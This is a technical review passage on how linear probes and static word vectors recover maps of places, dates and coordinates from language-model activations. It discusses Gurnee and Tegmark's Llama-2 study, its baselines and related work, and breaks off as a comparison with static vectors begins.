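# Geometric encodings of space, time and colour inside language models

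## Activations, probes and three meanings of "linear"

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make a prediction, it turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers. These lists can have a recognisable geometry. Researchers have drawn maps from the lists for city names, and found that the lists for the years of a century lie in order along a curve and those for colour words are arranged roughly as on a colour wheel.

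The map is the best-known case. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran tens of thousands of place names through Llama-2, a family of Meta models trained only on text. They fitted a simple formula from the models' internal vectors to latitude and longitude. The formula's predictions for places it had not been fitted on formed a rough map of the world. Text contains many clues about where places are, so some regularity of this kind is expected. It is less clear whether the map is flat or curved inside the model, how it formed, and whether the model uses it. Most answers to these questions use the word "linear", which can refer to at least three different claims.

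### From text to activations

A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It replaces each token with a vector from a lookup table and passes these vectors through a stack of *layers*. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention carries information between token positions, and then a small network called an MLP works on each position separately.

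*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the *residual stream*, a vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. At any depth, this vector is the original token embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

Here, an *activation* is the vector a model holds for one token at one layer while it processes a text. In the Llama-2 models it has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries. A place name often takes several tokens, and Gurnee and Tegmark used the vector at the last one, where the model has already processed the whole name. Single entries of the vector usually mean little. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and the weights of every layer to match, would leave the model's behaviour exactly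 the same. So researchers look for directions and shapes in the cloud of points that many activations form.

*Static word vectors* are older and simpler than transformer activations. An algorithm assigns each word one fixed vector, based on which other words tend to occur near it. The vector for "Paris" is the same in a sentence about France and in one about Texas, while a transformer's activation for "Paris" can differ between the two. Static vectors are known for supporting arithmetic on meanings. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result near "queen". Such arithmetic is not always reliable. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a popular set of static vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. Static vectors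 are still a useful baseline, because any information they already contain can be explained without a transformer.

Vectors with 8,192 dimensions can't be plotted directly, so most of the pictures in this literature come from *principal component analysis* (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The plots usually show the first two or three components. Because PCA considers only variance, not latitude or dates, a property can be present in the activations and still be hard to see in such a plot. In Gurnee and Tegmark's data, for example, the leading components mostly separated kinds of entity. Chris Olah adds in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that later components may be what gives a shape its correct distances, though it is tempting to dismiss them as noise when the shape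 looks clean in the early ones.

### How a linear probe works

A *linear probe* starts from a known property and asks whether a weighted sum of the activation's entries can predict it. For the map, the researcher runs $n$ place names through the model and stacks the activations from one layer as the rows of a matrix $A$, with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. The true latitudes and longitudes form a second matrix $Y$. The probe is a matrix of weights $W$ that brings $AW$ as close to $Y$ as possible, subject to a penalty on large weights:

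$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

This is *ridge regression*. The penalty is needed because a probe with thousands of weights per coordinate can fit its training examples by memorising them. $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Gurnee and Tegmark chose it by cross-validation, refitting the probe with some training examples left out and keeping the value that best predicted the omitted examples.

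The researcher then applies the finished probe to *held-out* names, which played no part in the fitting, and scores the predictions $\hat y_i$ against the true values $y_i$, whose mean is $\bar y$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction. A probe that predicted the mean for every place would score 0, and a worse probe would score below 0. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, trained probes on a vision model's activations to locate objects in scenes drawn in one style, then tested them on scenes in another. $R^2$ fell as low as −58.8, although the predictions still had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true positions. The scale of the activations had changed between styles, and a wrong scale lowers $R^2$ but not correlation.

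A high probe score also needs a baseline. In a simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, a linear probe recovered two hidden quantities almost perfectly from a network with random weights once the network was about 100 units wide. A wide network computes many random nonlinear functions of its input, and with enough of them, some weighted sum will approximate nearly any smooth target. The gap between trained and random networks is larger for real networks of practical size. Probes on a trained vision model, DINOv3, reached an average $R^2$ of 0.88 for object positions, against 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. Tuning $\lambda$ by cross-validation raised the random-weight score to 0.66, so a poorly tuned baseline can exaggerate the effect of training.

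Even a well-controlled probe score doesn't show that the model uses the information. If latitude lay along some direction at layer 50, and the weights of every later layer multiplied that direction by zero, a probe at layer 50 would succeed, but erasing the direction would not change the output. Lee and colleagues distinguish the *formation* of a representation from its *use*. Evidence of use requires an *intervention*, in which the researcher changes the activation during processing and observes the effect on the model's output.

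Kumar and Prasad (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, separate four claims that probe accuracy does not distinguish: that a concept is decodable, that its activations form a particular shape, that the shape belongs to this concept and not to a related one, and that the output depends on the shape. In their study of arithmetic in language models, nearly every concept was decodable, but the decoded directions overlapped substantially, so a probe for one quantity may be detecting another.

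### Three claims under one word

The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" has spread quickly. Lee and colleagues counted 16 papers that used it by the end of 2023 and 612 by the end of 2025. The common gloss is that networks represent features as directions in activation space, which leaves room for at least these readings:

- The property is *linearly decodable*: a linear probe can recover it.
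- The points are *flat*: as the property varies, the activations move along a straight line or, for a property with two independent parts such as latitude and longitude, across a flat plane.
- The property has *one direction*: a single vector carries it, so that a higher value means more of that vector and nothing else in the activation changes.

A representation can easily be linear in one of these senses but not another. A flat map of cities needs two directions, one for each coordinate. If a model placed cities along a straight line according to the logarithm of their population, the line would have a single direction, but a linear probe for population would do badly, because equal steps along the line would correspond to equal ratios of population, not equal differences.

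Olah makes a related complaint about the definition that he and his colleagues had popularised, which conflated two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that they are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that different features combine by addition and a feature grows stronger by scaling. Olah considers the second claim deeper. It allows a feature to occupy several dimensions, so a feature that forms a loop can still be *linear* in this sense.

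The word "direction" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to either of two lists of $d$ numbers. One is the weights of a probe, which describe how to measure a property from an activation. The other is the vector by which an activation moves when the property changes. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows why the two can't be treated as the same in general. If we double the first entry of every activation, the first entry of the movement also doubles, but the first weight of the probe has to halve to give the same prediction.

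### A parabola and a circle

Suppose a model represents a property $z$, which runs from −1 to 1, as the point $(z, z^2)$. A probe with weights $(1, 0)$ returns $z$ exactly, so the property is linearly decodable with an $R^2$ of 1. But the points lie on a parabola rather than a straight line, and no single direction corresponds to an increase in $z$. Raising $z$ from −1 to 0 moves the point by $(1, -1)$, while raising it from 0 to 1 moves it by $(1, 1)$. The probe works because the first coordinate is $z$ itself and the second gets zero weight.

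*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) uses a longer version of this construction, with higher powers of $z$, to suggest why a network might curve its representations. Each layer begins with linear operations on its input, so if $z^2$ and $z^3$ are already among the coordinates, a later layer can compute any cubic function of $z$ with one weighted sum. It could not do this if the representation were a straight line.

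Kutluozen and colleagues measure how much of the representation a probe overlooks by running the regression backwards, predicting the activations from the property. They call the score reverse $R^2$. For the parabola, with $z$ spread evenly over its range, it is 15/19, or about 0.79. Stretching the second coordinate to make the points $(z, 10z^2)$ lowers it to about 0.04, while the forward probe still scores 1. PCA would now pick the stretched axis as its leading component, and $z = -0.5$ and $z = 0.5$ have the same value on that axis. Someone who relied on the leading component alone would miss the sign of a property that a probe recovers without error. However, Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful encoding along a curve also scores low, so a low reverse score does not mean that the model has encoded the property badly.

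A circle causes a different problem for a linear probe. Suppose a model represents the date as an angle $\theta$, which starts at 0° on 1 January and goes once around in a year, and places it at $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. A linear probe recovers the cosine and sine perfectly, since they are the coordinates, but it cannot recover the angle. Any weighted sum of the two coordinates, plus a constant, is a smooth wave that ends the year where it began, whereas the angle rises steadily to 360° and then jumps back to zero. For dates spread evenly through the year, the best such wave has an $R^2$ of $6/\pi^2$, about 0.61. Its worst errors are at the jump, where it assigns both 31 December and 1 January to the beginning of July.

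The activations in this example determine the date exactly, although a score of 0.61 would suggest that they encode it only partly. The date can be recovered by decoding the sine and cosine and then applying an arctangent, which is nonlinear. Whether the probe succeeds depends on how the researcher defines the target. Lee and colleagues give a real case from a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes that classified the discs as black or white reached 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the targets became "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is testable only when it specifies the model, the layer, the property and the set of inputs.

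A property can therefore be correctly described as both "linear" and "curved" in the same activations. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes such a case in activations that vary with the mean of a bell-shaped distribution. Linear probes could tell different values of the mean apart at every layer, but a probe trained at one value worked only for nearby values, because the activations follow a curved path as the mean changes. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) points out that on a curved surface, a linear probe measures the chord (the straight line) between two clusters rather than the longer route along the surface.

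### Two senses of "world model"

Maps drawn from activations have become evidence in an argument over whether language models contain a *world model*. The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that the term has no agreed definition and is applied to game-playing agents, video generators, language models and climate simulators.

In a weak sense, a world model is an internal structure, which can be static, that represents how things in the world are arranged and that the system uses to make predictions or answer questions. A layout of cities would qualify if a language model used it to say which of two cities is further north.

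In the strong sense, a world model is a simulator. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes internal simulators that learn both the structure of an environment and its dynamics. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026) expresses this as $s' \sim p(s' \mid s, a)$, where the model takes the present state $s$ of the world and an action $a$ and produces a next state $s'$. Repeating this step gives a sequence of imagined future states, and a planner can compare the sequences that follow from different actions. In reinforcement learning, where the term has its most settled meaning, such a model usually comes with a component that predicts reward.

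A map of cities could supply part of the state $s$, but it has no rule for what happens next. Gurnee and Tegmark write that representations of space and time do not amount to a dynamic causal world model, and call them "basic ingredients" of one. They conjecture that a fuller causal model underlies the maps, but say they have not shown this.

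## Reading places and dates from activations with linear probes

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for world models in the most literal sense, by trying to extract an actual map from language models. Their datasets ranged from the whole Earth to a single city, and from three thousand years of history to ten years of news. Later studies have reused their data and method, so it matters how they chose the names in the datasets and which mistakes they guarded against.

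### Six collections of names

The first collection has 39,585 places from around the world, including cities, lakes, buildings and railway stations. Gurnee and Tegmark took them from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and dropped any place whose article had fewer than 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020, since a language model might not have learned about it. The second collection has 29,997 places in the contiguous United States and adds colleges, counties and zip codes. The third comes from New York City's open data and has 19,838 schools, churches, bridges, housing projects and similar sites.

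The other three collections concern time. One has 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, with at most 350 from any decade, and the probe must predict the year of death. For 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, it must predict the release date, and for 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020, the publication date. Many headlines don't describe anything datable, so Gurnee and Tegmark kept only those from the first ten pages of the print edition and from news desks that cover current events, and removed any with a question mark.

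About a quarter of the world places had a state or province after the name, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". The probe reads the activation at the last token, which would have come from the name of the state or province, so Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote such names in the form "Iowa's Dallas County". They put the creator's name before each song, film or book because many titles are too generic to identify a work. They also kept all works by one creator on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise a probe could have learned roughly when Stephen King wrote from one of his novels in the training data, and used that to date another in the test data.

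The data favour the English-speaking world, since all the world places come from English Wikipedia. Gurnee and Tegmark also noticed that the United Kingdom has far more railway stations in the data than any other country. A probe could exploit an imbalance like this, because being a railway station becomes weak evidence of a British latitude.

### Scores by layer and model size

They ran every name through the three Llama-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts), and through six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted a separate ridge probe at each layer.

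Scores climb smoothly through the first half of the layers and then level off. This fits earlier work on how language models recall facts, which found that early and middle MLP layers supply information about a subject, usually at the last token of its name. Larger models score higher. The Llama-2 models also do much better than the Pythia models, which Gurnee and Tegmark suspect is because they were trained on more text (about 2 trillion tokens, against 300 billion for Pythia). Model size may also explain why Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard concluded in 2021 that language models learn only "limited" geography, since their largest model had 345 million parameters.

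The table gives $R^2$ on held-out names for linear probes placed 60% of the way through each Llama-2 model.

| Collection | Names | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
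| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Even the best of these maps is rough. An $R^2$ of 0.911 leaves 8.9% of the variance unexplained, and the square root of 0.089 is about 0.3, so a typical error is about three-tenths of the spread of the places. A reader could recognise the continents on such a map but couldn't use it to find a town.

New York City is the one place where the probes clearly failed. Gurnee and Tegmark expected a low score because few people write about individual schools and housing projects. They were somewhat encouraged by the jump in score between the 13B and 70B models, and suggested that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of single cities.

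To test linearity, Gurnee and Tegmark compared the linear probes with small neural networks that had one hidden layer of 256 units and could therefore fit nonlinear relationships. Across three models and six collections, the nonlinear probe scored higher in nine of the eighteen comparisons, never by more than 0.020. It scored lower in the other nine, most of all on headlines in the 7B model, where the score fell from 0.564 to 0.467. They call this strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, then add that the properties are "at the very least" linearly decodable. The test supports only the weaker claim, because a linear probe can also perfectly read a value encoded along a parabola, as in the earlier example, and a nonlinear probe would show no improvement there either.

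The gain from nonlinear probes is sometimes larger. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) studies models that have to piece together a map from local descriptions, and finds that nonlinear probes recover positions considerably more accurately than linear ones.

### What the robustness checks rule out

Models seem to represent where a place is even when the prompt doesn't request it. Gurnee and Tegmark put various prompts before the names, including direct questions such as a request for the latitude and longitude. These questions made almost no difference to how accurately probes recovered locations, and neither did hints that a place was in the United States or in New York. This makes sense for a model trained to predict text. The sentence after "Lyon" could concern the weather, the food or the distance to Paris, so having the main facts about Lyon ready helps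 the model predict it.

The information is still sensitive to what comes before the name. Putting ten random tokens in front of each name lowered the scores by an amount that surprised Gurnee and Tegmark. Writing the names in capitals lowered them somewhat less, and they explain that the unusual spelling probably disturbs the early layers, where the model joins the pieces of a name into one unit. The only change that clearly helped was reading the activation at a full stop after a headline, which made headlines easier to date and suggests that the model summarises the sentence there.

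The probes might also have memorised their training data, so Gurnee and Tegmark reduced the activations to their leading principal components and trained probes with a hundredth to a thousandth as many weights. They scored these small probes on $R^2$ and on rank correlation, which measures only whether the predictions are in the right order. Rank correlation rose much faster than $R^2$ as they added components. They conclude that space and time account for enough of the variation in the activations to appear within the top dozen or so components, and that the additional weights in a larger probe mostly convert the model's scale into degrees and years.

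A model might represent the latitude of cities along one direction and the latitude of lakes along an unrelated one, and a probe trained on both would add the two directions together. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any examples of one kind of entity and tested them on that kind. They did the same with whole blocks of the data, leaving out a country, state or borough, or a century, decade or year.

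For these tests they report *proximity error*, because the same error in kilometres matters more in some regions than in others. Missing by 500 km is serious on the East Coast of the United States, but less so in Siberia, where there may be nothing else nearby. If the probe places Lyon 300 km from its true position, Lyon's proximity error is the share of all names that the probe places within 300 km of the real Lyon. Zero is best, and random guessing gives 0.5. The figures below are for Llama-2-70B. "Included" means that the probe's training data contained other names from the same block or of the same kind.

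| Collection | Block | Block included | Block held out | Kind included | Kind held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| US places | state | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City places | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
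| News headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

Models seem to represent latitude in largely the same way for cities and lakes, since the probe's errors rise only modestly on kinds of place it was not trained on. The main exception is songs, films and books. The probe still put the unseen kind of work in nearly the right order, but it got the dates wrong as a group. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the different kinds of work are not evenly distributed over the decades. The error for headlines also rises by half.

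### Countries or coordinates?

The block tests address a rival explanation that Gurnee and Tegmark raised against their own result. They expect a language model to have a feature for each country, something like "is in France", with every feature on its own nearly perpendicular direction. Call the direction for country $c$ $u_c$, and suppose that a place in that country simply has the activation $u_c$. Then a probe can use the weights

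$$w = \sum_c \text{lat}_c\, u_c$$

where $\text{lat}_c$ is the latitude of the country's centre. Applied to any place in France, the probe returns the latitude of the centre of France. Do the same for longitude, and the result is a decent map of the world, drawn from a model with no notion that France is next to Spain. All the geography came from the labels that the researcher gave the probe.

Training a probe without one country's places distinguishes the two cases. If the directions are perpendicular, a probe trained without French places has no weight along the French direction. It would predict a default position for them near the middle of its training data, and the same would happen for every other country left out.

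The error for unseen countries more than doubled, from 0.071 to 0.164, but stayed far below 0.5. Plots of the predictions show that the probe usually placed an unseen country in the right direction from the average of the training data, but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark read this as weak evidence that the models have learned spatial features of their own, while the probe memorises how to convert them into human coordinates.

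The test rules out only the simplest version of the rival explanation, as they acknowledge. The model might still have a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that don't follow national borders, such as features for South America, the Andes and Spanish-speaking countries. A probe trained without any Bolivian places would still learn from Peru and Chile how those features relate to latitude and longitude. It would then place Bolivia in the right general direction but miss its exact position, which is also the pattern in the plots.

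The probes' error rose much less on unseen centuries than on unseen countries. For historical figures it rose only from 0.115 to 0.119. But most centuries in the data have a neighbour on each side, and features such as "medieval" or "Roman" apply to neighbouring centuries, just as "Andean" applies to neighbouring countries. In New York, the error on an unseen borough reached 0.433, which is close to guessing.

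Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the models contain a "discretized hierarchical mesh" instead of plain latitude and longitude. The mesh would be a set of reference points at several levels of detail, from continents and countries down to perhaps neighbourhoods. The model would represent each place as a weighted combination of the nearest reference points at every level. Larger models would have more points and more levels. Gurnee and Tegmark did not test this conjecture.

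If something like the mesh exists, the distinction between countries and coordinates is less sharp, because "is in France" would be one coarse reference point. Whether such features form a map would depend on how similar their directions are to one another. If the directions for France and Spain are more alike than those for France and Japan, part of the geography is in the model, and the probe doesn't have to supply all of it. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest following a model through training to see whether separate "is in this place" features form a coherent geometry at a particular point or gradually.

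They also found single neurons whose activity tracks location or date, which they offer as evidence that the models use this information. Testing that requires intervening on the activations and measuring how the model's output changes.

### How much the names give away

A probe's score also depends on how much information the name itself contains about the place or date. For example, "Iowa's Dallas County" includes the state. Moving the state to the front kept it away from the last token, but it was still in the model's input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well spelling alone predicts the coordinates and dates, without using a language model. He counted the sequences of two to four characters in each of the 186,669 names and fitted several kinds of regression from these counts to the coordinates or dates, using the same split into training and test names as the original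 study.

Spelling goes surprisingly far. It reaches an $R^2$ of 0.61 for world places, 0.46 for US places, 0.60 for historical figures and 0.45 for headlines. It does poorly only on songs, films and books, at 0.16, possibly because the test works all have creators whom the regression has never met. Garg treats these scores as a floor and asks how much of the distance from the floor to a perfect score the probe covers:

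$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{spelling}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{spelling}}}$$

For world places in Llama-2-70B, this fraction is (0.91 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or 0.77. It is 0.75 for US places, 0.86 for songs, films and books, 0.58 for historical figures and 0.54 for headlines. The result for world places therefore remains strong on this measure. The headline result for the 7B model looks much weaker, because its raw score of 0.56 covers only 21% of the distance.

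For New York, the Llama-2 probes do not clearly outperform spelling. Spelling scores 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.37. Llama-2-70B, at 0.36, is inside that interval, and Llama-2-7B, at 0.22, is below it. Garg repeated the 7B probe to check his method and got 0.218, against the original 0.219. Names in New York often contain a borough or a number, and larger models may make better use of such hints, which could explain the improvement with size that Gurnee and Tegmark found encouraging. The activations may still contain some knowledge of the city. A model could discard details of spelling and hold other information instead, and comparing the two scores would then understate what the model adds.

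Garg's values of $U$ are approximate. Setting the ceiling at a perfect score may understate how well the probes do, because nobody could place every name exactly, while a better use of spelling would raise the floor. The floor also doesn't account for ordinary associations between words, such as "Lyon" appearing near "France". Static word vectors are the natural baseline for these associations, and *World Properties without World Models* (2026) applies them to named entities, using vectors trained on Wikipedia.

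### An axis from a handful of examples

Researchers can also limit what the probe contributes by giving it almost no labels. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, using commercial embedding models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI. These models turn a whole text into one vector, mainly for search, and outsiders can obtain the vectors without seeing the layers that produce them.

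The method builds an axis without regression. The researcher picks a few pairs of examples from opposite ends of a scale, say a far northern and a far southern place, subtracts one vector from the other within each pair, and adds up the differences. The score of any other text is the cosine of the angle between its vector and the axis. With two pairs per axis and a Google model, the scores for well-known landmarks correlated with true latitude at 0.80 and true longitude at 0.94. Machu Picchu and Stonehenge scored close to their true positions, but the Statue of Liberty did not, perhaps because it has replicas all over the world or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

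Four labelled places can't fix the positions of a hundred countries on an axis, so the order of the rest has to come mostly from the vectors, which bears on the country-membership explanation. But vectors that group places by region, language or culture would also produce much of this order. In a second test, Feuerstein and colleagues gave the models well-known populated places from Gurnee and Tegmark's world collection, each with its country, as in "Manhattan, United States". They ordered the places along three arcs of longitude and measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement was 0.79 from Manhattan to Budapest, 0.45 from Budapest to Tokyo, and 0.85 from Tokyo east to Manhattan. The last arc crosses the line where longitude jumps from 180° east to 180° west, which they take as a hint that the models represent longitude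 as a loop.

For time, Feuerstein and colleagues used State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019. An axis defined by three pairs of speeches put the addresses in nearly the right order for a Voyage AI model, with a $\tau$ of 0.79, against 0.59 for OpenAI's ada-002. They also tested news from May 2020 to October 2025, with one averaged vector per day. An axis worked well for days between the examples that defined it and failed for days before or after them. They conclude that the axis reflects the drift of topics over a particular period and that the vectors contain no universal direction of time. Their models and texts differ from those of the original study, but the result is a reason for caution about that study's small error on unseen centuries, because a probe trained on the eleventh and thirteenth centuries only has to interpolate to reach the twelfth.

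### Remembering places and filling gaps

All of this work starts from names that probably appeared in the models' training data. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how models handle locations that were absent from it. The paper distinguishes recalling the description paired with a location in training from producing a suitable description for a location in a region the training data did not cover.

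Chu and colleagues took their data from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London, in which hosts write phrases like "five-minute walk from the beach". A language model extracted the phrases about location, which gave 226,250 pairs of coordinates and descriptions for Los Angeles and 220,183 for London. The researchers laid a grid over each city, with cells about half a kilometre wide in Los Angeles and a little over a kilometre wide in London, and withheld a random fifth of the cells. They then fine-tuned three openly available models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, to describe a location from its position.

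They gave the model the position in five forms. The first three were coordinates written as ordinary text (such as "(34.062403, -118.372775)"), the label of a grid cell, and a geohash, a short code in which nearby locations often share their first characters. The fourth was a *continuous encoding*, in which a small added network turns the coordinates into a vector that enters the model in place of a word. Nearby locations get similar vectors. The fifth combined this vector with the text.

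Chu and colleagues scored each model by having it write four descriptions of each location and comparing them with what hosts there had written. The table shows one of their two measures, BERTScore, which is higher when the meaning is similar, even if the wording differs.

| City and model | Seen locations, text | Seen locations, encoding | Withheld cells, text | Withheld cells, encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
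| Los Angeles, gpt-oss-20b | 0.558 | 0.556 | 0.533 | 0.552 |
| Los Angeles, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.562 | 0.554 | 0.535 | 0.543 |
| Los Angeles, Gemma-4-12B | 0.557 | 0.552 | 0.542 | 0.545 |
| London, gpt-oss-20b | 0.566 | 0.573 | 0.552 | 0.561 |
| London, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.585 | 0.577 | 0.558 | 0.561 |
| London, Gemma-4-12B | 0.583 | 0.568 | 0.560 | 0.562 |

Coordinates as text did better at seen locations in five of the six cases, plausibly because a model can use a string of digits as a unique label for a description. In the withheld cells, the continuous encoding did better in all six. Both beat a simple method that copies descriptions from the four nearest training locations, which scored 0.521 in Los Angeles and 0.531 in London, so the fine-tuned models had learned something about how the two cities vary from place to place. The encoding's advantage over text is small, though, between 0.002 and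 0.020, and the scores come without any measure of how much they would change with retraining.

Grid labels did worst in the withheld cells, below even the copying method. A label such as "cell 4,071" carries no information about neighbouring cells, and the model had never seen the labels of the withheld cells. The country-membership explanation involves the same kind of code on a larger scale. When each region has a separate, unrelated code, nothing learned about one region carries over to another.

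The copying method became much worse for locations more than about 200 metres from the nearest training example. The fine-tuned models declined more slowly, and the versions with the continuous encoding did best at the greatest distances. To test whether the generated descriptions were useful, Chu and colleagues trained a separate system to find a location from its description, with and without the generated descriptions as extra training examples. They counted how often the true location fell within the top-scoring 1% of the city. In London, the best set of generated descriptions raised this share from 55.1% to 56.0%.

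Chu and colleagues also probed the models' activations. The probes recovered the coordinates of a described location more accurately from the fine-tuned models than from the originals. Accuracy was usually highest near the last layer, whereas scores in Llama-2 had levelled off halfway through the layers. These results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the probes were nonlinear and the descriptions were divided at random instead of by region. Phrases from a single listing could therefore appear in both the training and the test data.

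Chu and colleagues also analysed activations without a probe. For points across each city, they recorded the activation just before the model began its description, sorted the activations into ten groups by similarity, and coloured the points on a map by group. In models with the continuous encoding, the groups formed compact, connected regions. Some of this smoothness may come directly from the input, which already gives nearby points similar vectors.

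The original models, which received coordinates as text, showed only faint horizontal and vertical bands. Their descriptions were also poor. In Los Angeles, all three models had lower BERTScores than descriptions picked at random from the training data. Part of the gap may be stylistic, since the models had not been trained to write like Airbnb hosts. Chu and colleagues conclude that the models contained little knowledge of the two cities. Their task also reverses the probe's, since the model must go from coordinates to a place. A probe may be able to read Lyon's coordinates from a model's activations even if the model cannot identify Lyon from those coordinates.

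## How much static word vectors recover of the same places and dates

Researchers drew maps from text long before anyone probed a transformer. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested the idea that "cities that are located together are debated together" on 50 large cities in the United States. They used *latent semantic analysis* (LSA), which counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph of a collection and compresses the counts into a 300-number vector for each word. Two cities get similar vectors if they appear with similar words, even if no paragraph mentions both. They then used multidimensional scaling to arrange the 50 names on a plane so that cities with similar vectors lay close together.

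Although the procedure used no coordinates, the plane's two axes correlated with longitude (0.29 to 0.61 across three newspapers) and latitude (0.32 to 0.44). When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a blank sheet, the average of their maps reached 0.81 and 0.83. Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville might have similar vectors only because both appear next to "Tennessee". To check this, Louwerse and Zwaan counted how often two cities occurred within five words of each other in a trillion-word web corpus. These counts gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.32.

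A map made this way has no fixed orientation, because its mirror image fits the similarities equally well. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) describes this as a limitation of the earlier result, since fixed axes are a main property of a Euclidean space. Later studies used regression on known coordinates, which removes the ambiguity.

In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) fitted a regression from Word2Vec vectors, which are static and were learned from news, to hundreds of database entries for 260 countries and 1,645 cities. They held out a fifth of the countries and a fifth of the cities for testing. For countries, the regression predicted latitude and longitude better than any other numerical entries. It also did well on telephone calling codes, which follow regions of the world. It did worse than a constant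 guess on ISO numeric country codes, which are in roughly alphabetical order and are unrelated to how people write about a country.

For the held-out cities, distances between the predicted positions correlated with real distances at 0.88, while the raw similarity of the vectors correlated with them at only 0.45 in absolute value. In the raw vectors, German and Spanish cities lie too far apart, and Mexican and Spanish cities too close together. The regression corrected most of this cultural distortion, though it still put Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, near Seychelles and Mauritius.

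Accuracy depends a good deal on the choice of vectors. *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings* (Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues, 2017) fitted linear maps from many sets of static vectors to positions on a globe, with 124 cities for training and 316 for testing. The median error ranged from 1,159 km for LSA trained on Wikipedia to 3,086 km for a small version of GloVe, compared with about 10,000 km for random placement. The worst errors came mainly from shared names. For example, the vector for "Kobe" reflects the basketball player Kobe Bryant more than the Japanese city.

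*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) made the first direct comparison with transformers, using 3,527 cities. It measured how much lower a probe's error was than that of the same probe trained on shuffled coordinates. With a linear probe, the reduction was 0.498 for Word2Vec, 0.364 for GPT-2 and 0.555 for BERT-large, the best of the five transformers. With a small neural network probe, Word2Vec had the largest reduction, at 0.666, against 0.585 for BERT-large. Liétard and colleagues concluded that the transformers were not significantly better overall. The comparison was uneven, however, because Word2Vec was trained on at least 100 billion words and BERT on about 3.3 billion.

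Gurnee and Tegmark cite all four of these studies. They set aside the older work on word statistics because it covered "only a few hundred well known cities" and found fairly weak correlations, and they attribute the result of Liétard and colleagues to the small size of the models. Their criticism of the older work fits Louwerse and Zwaan, but it does not fit Gupta and colleagues well, who used 1,645 cities and found a correlation of 0.88. Gurnee and Tegmark did not test static vectors on their own datasets, so their paper leaves open how much of the Llama-2 map such vectors could reproduce.

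### The Llama-2 names without a language model

In *World Properties without World Models*, Elan Barenholtz ran the missing comparison. He used the world places and historical figures from the original study, with the same split into training and test names and the same kind of probe. Instead of an activation, he gave the probe the average of the static vectors of the words in each name. No network processes the name, and word order makes no difference.

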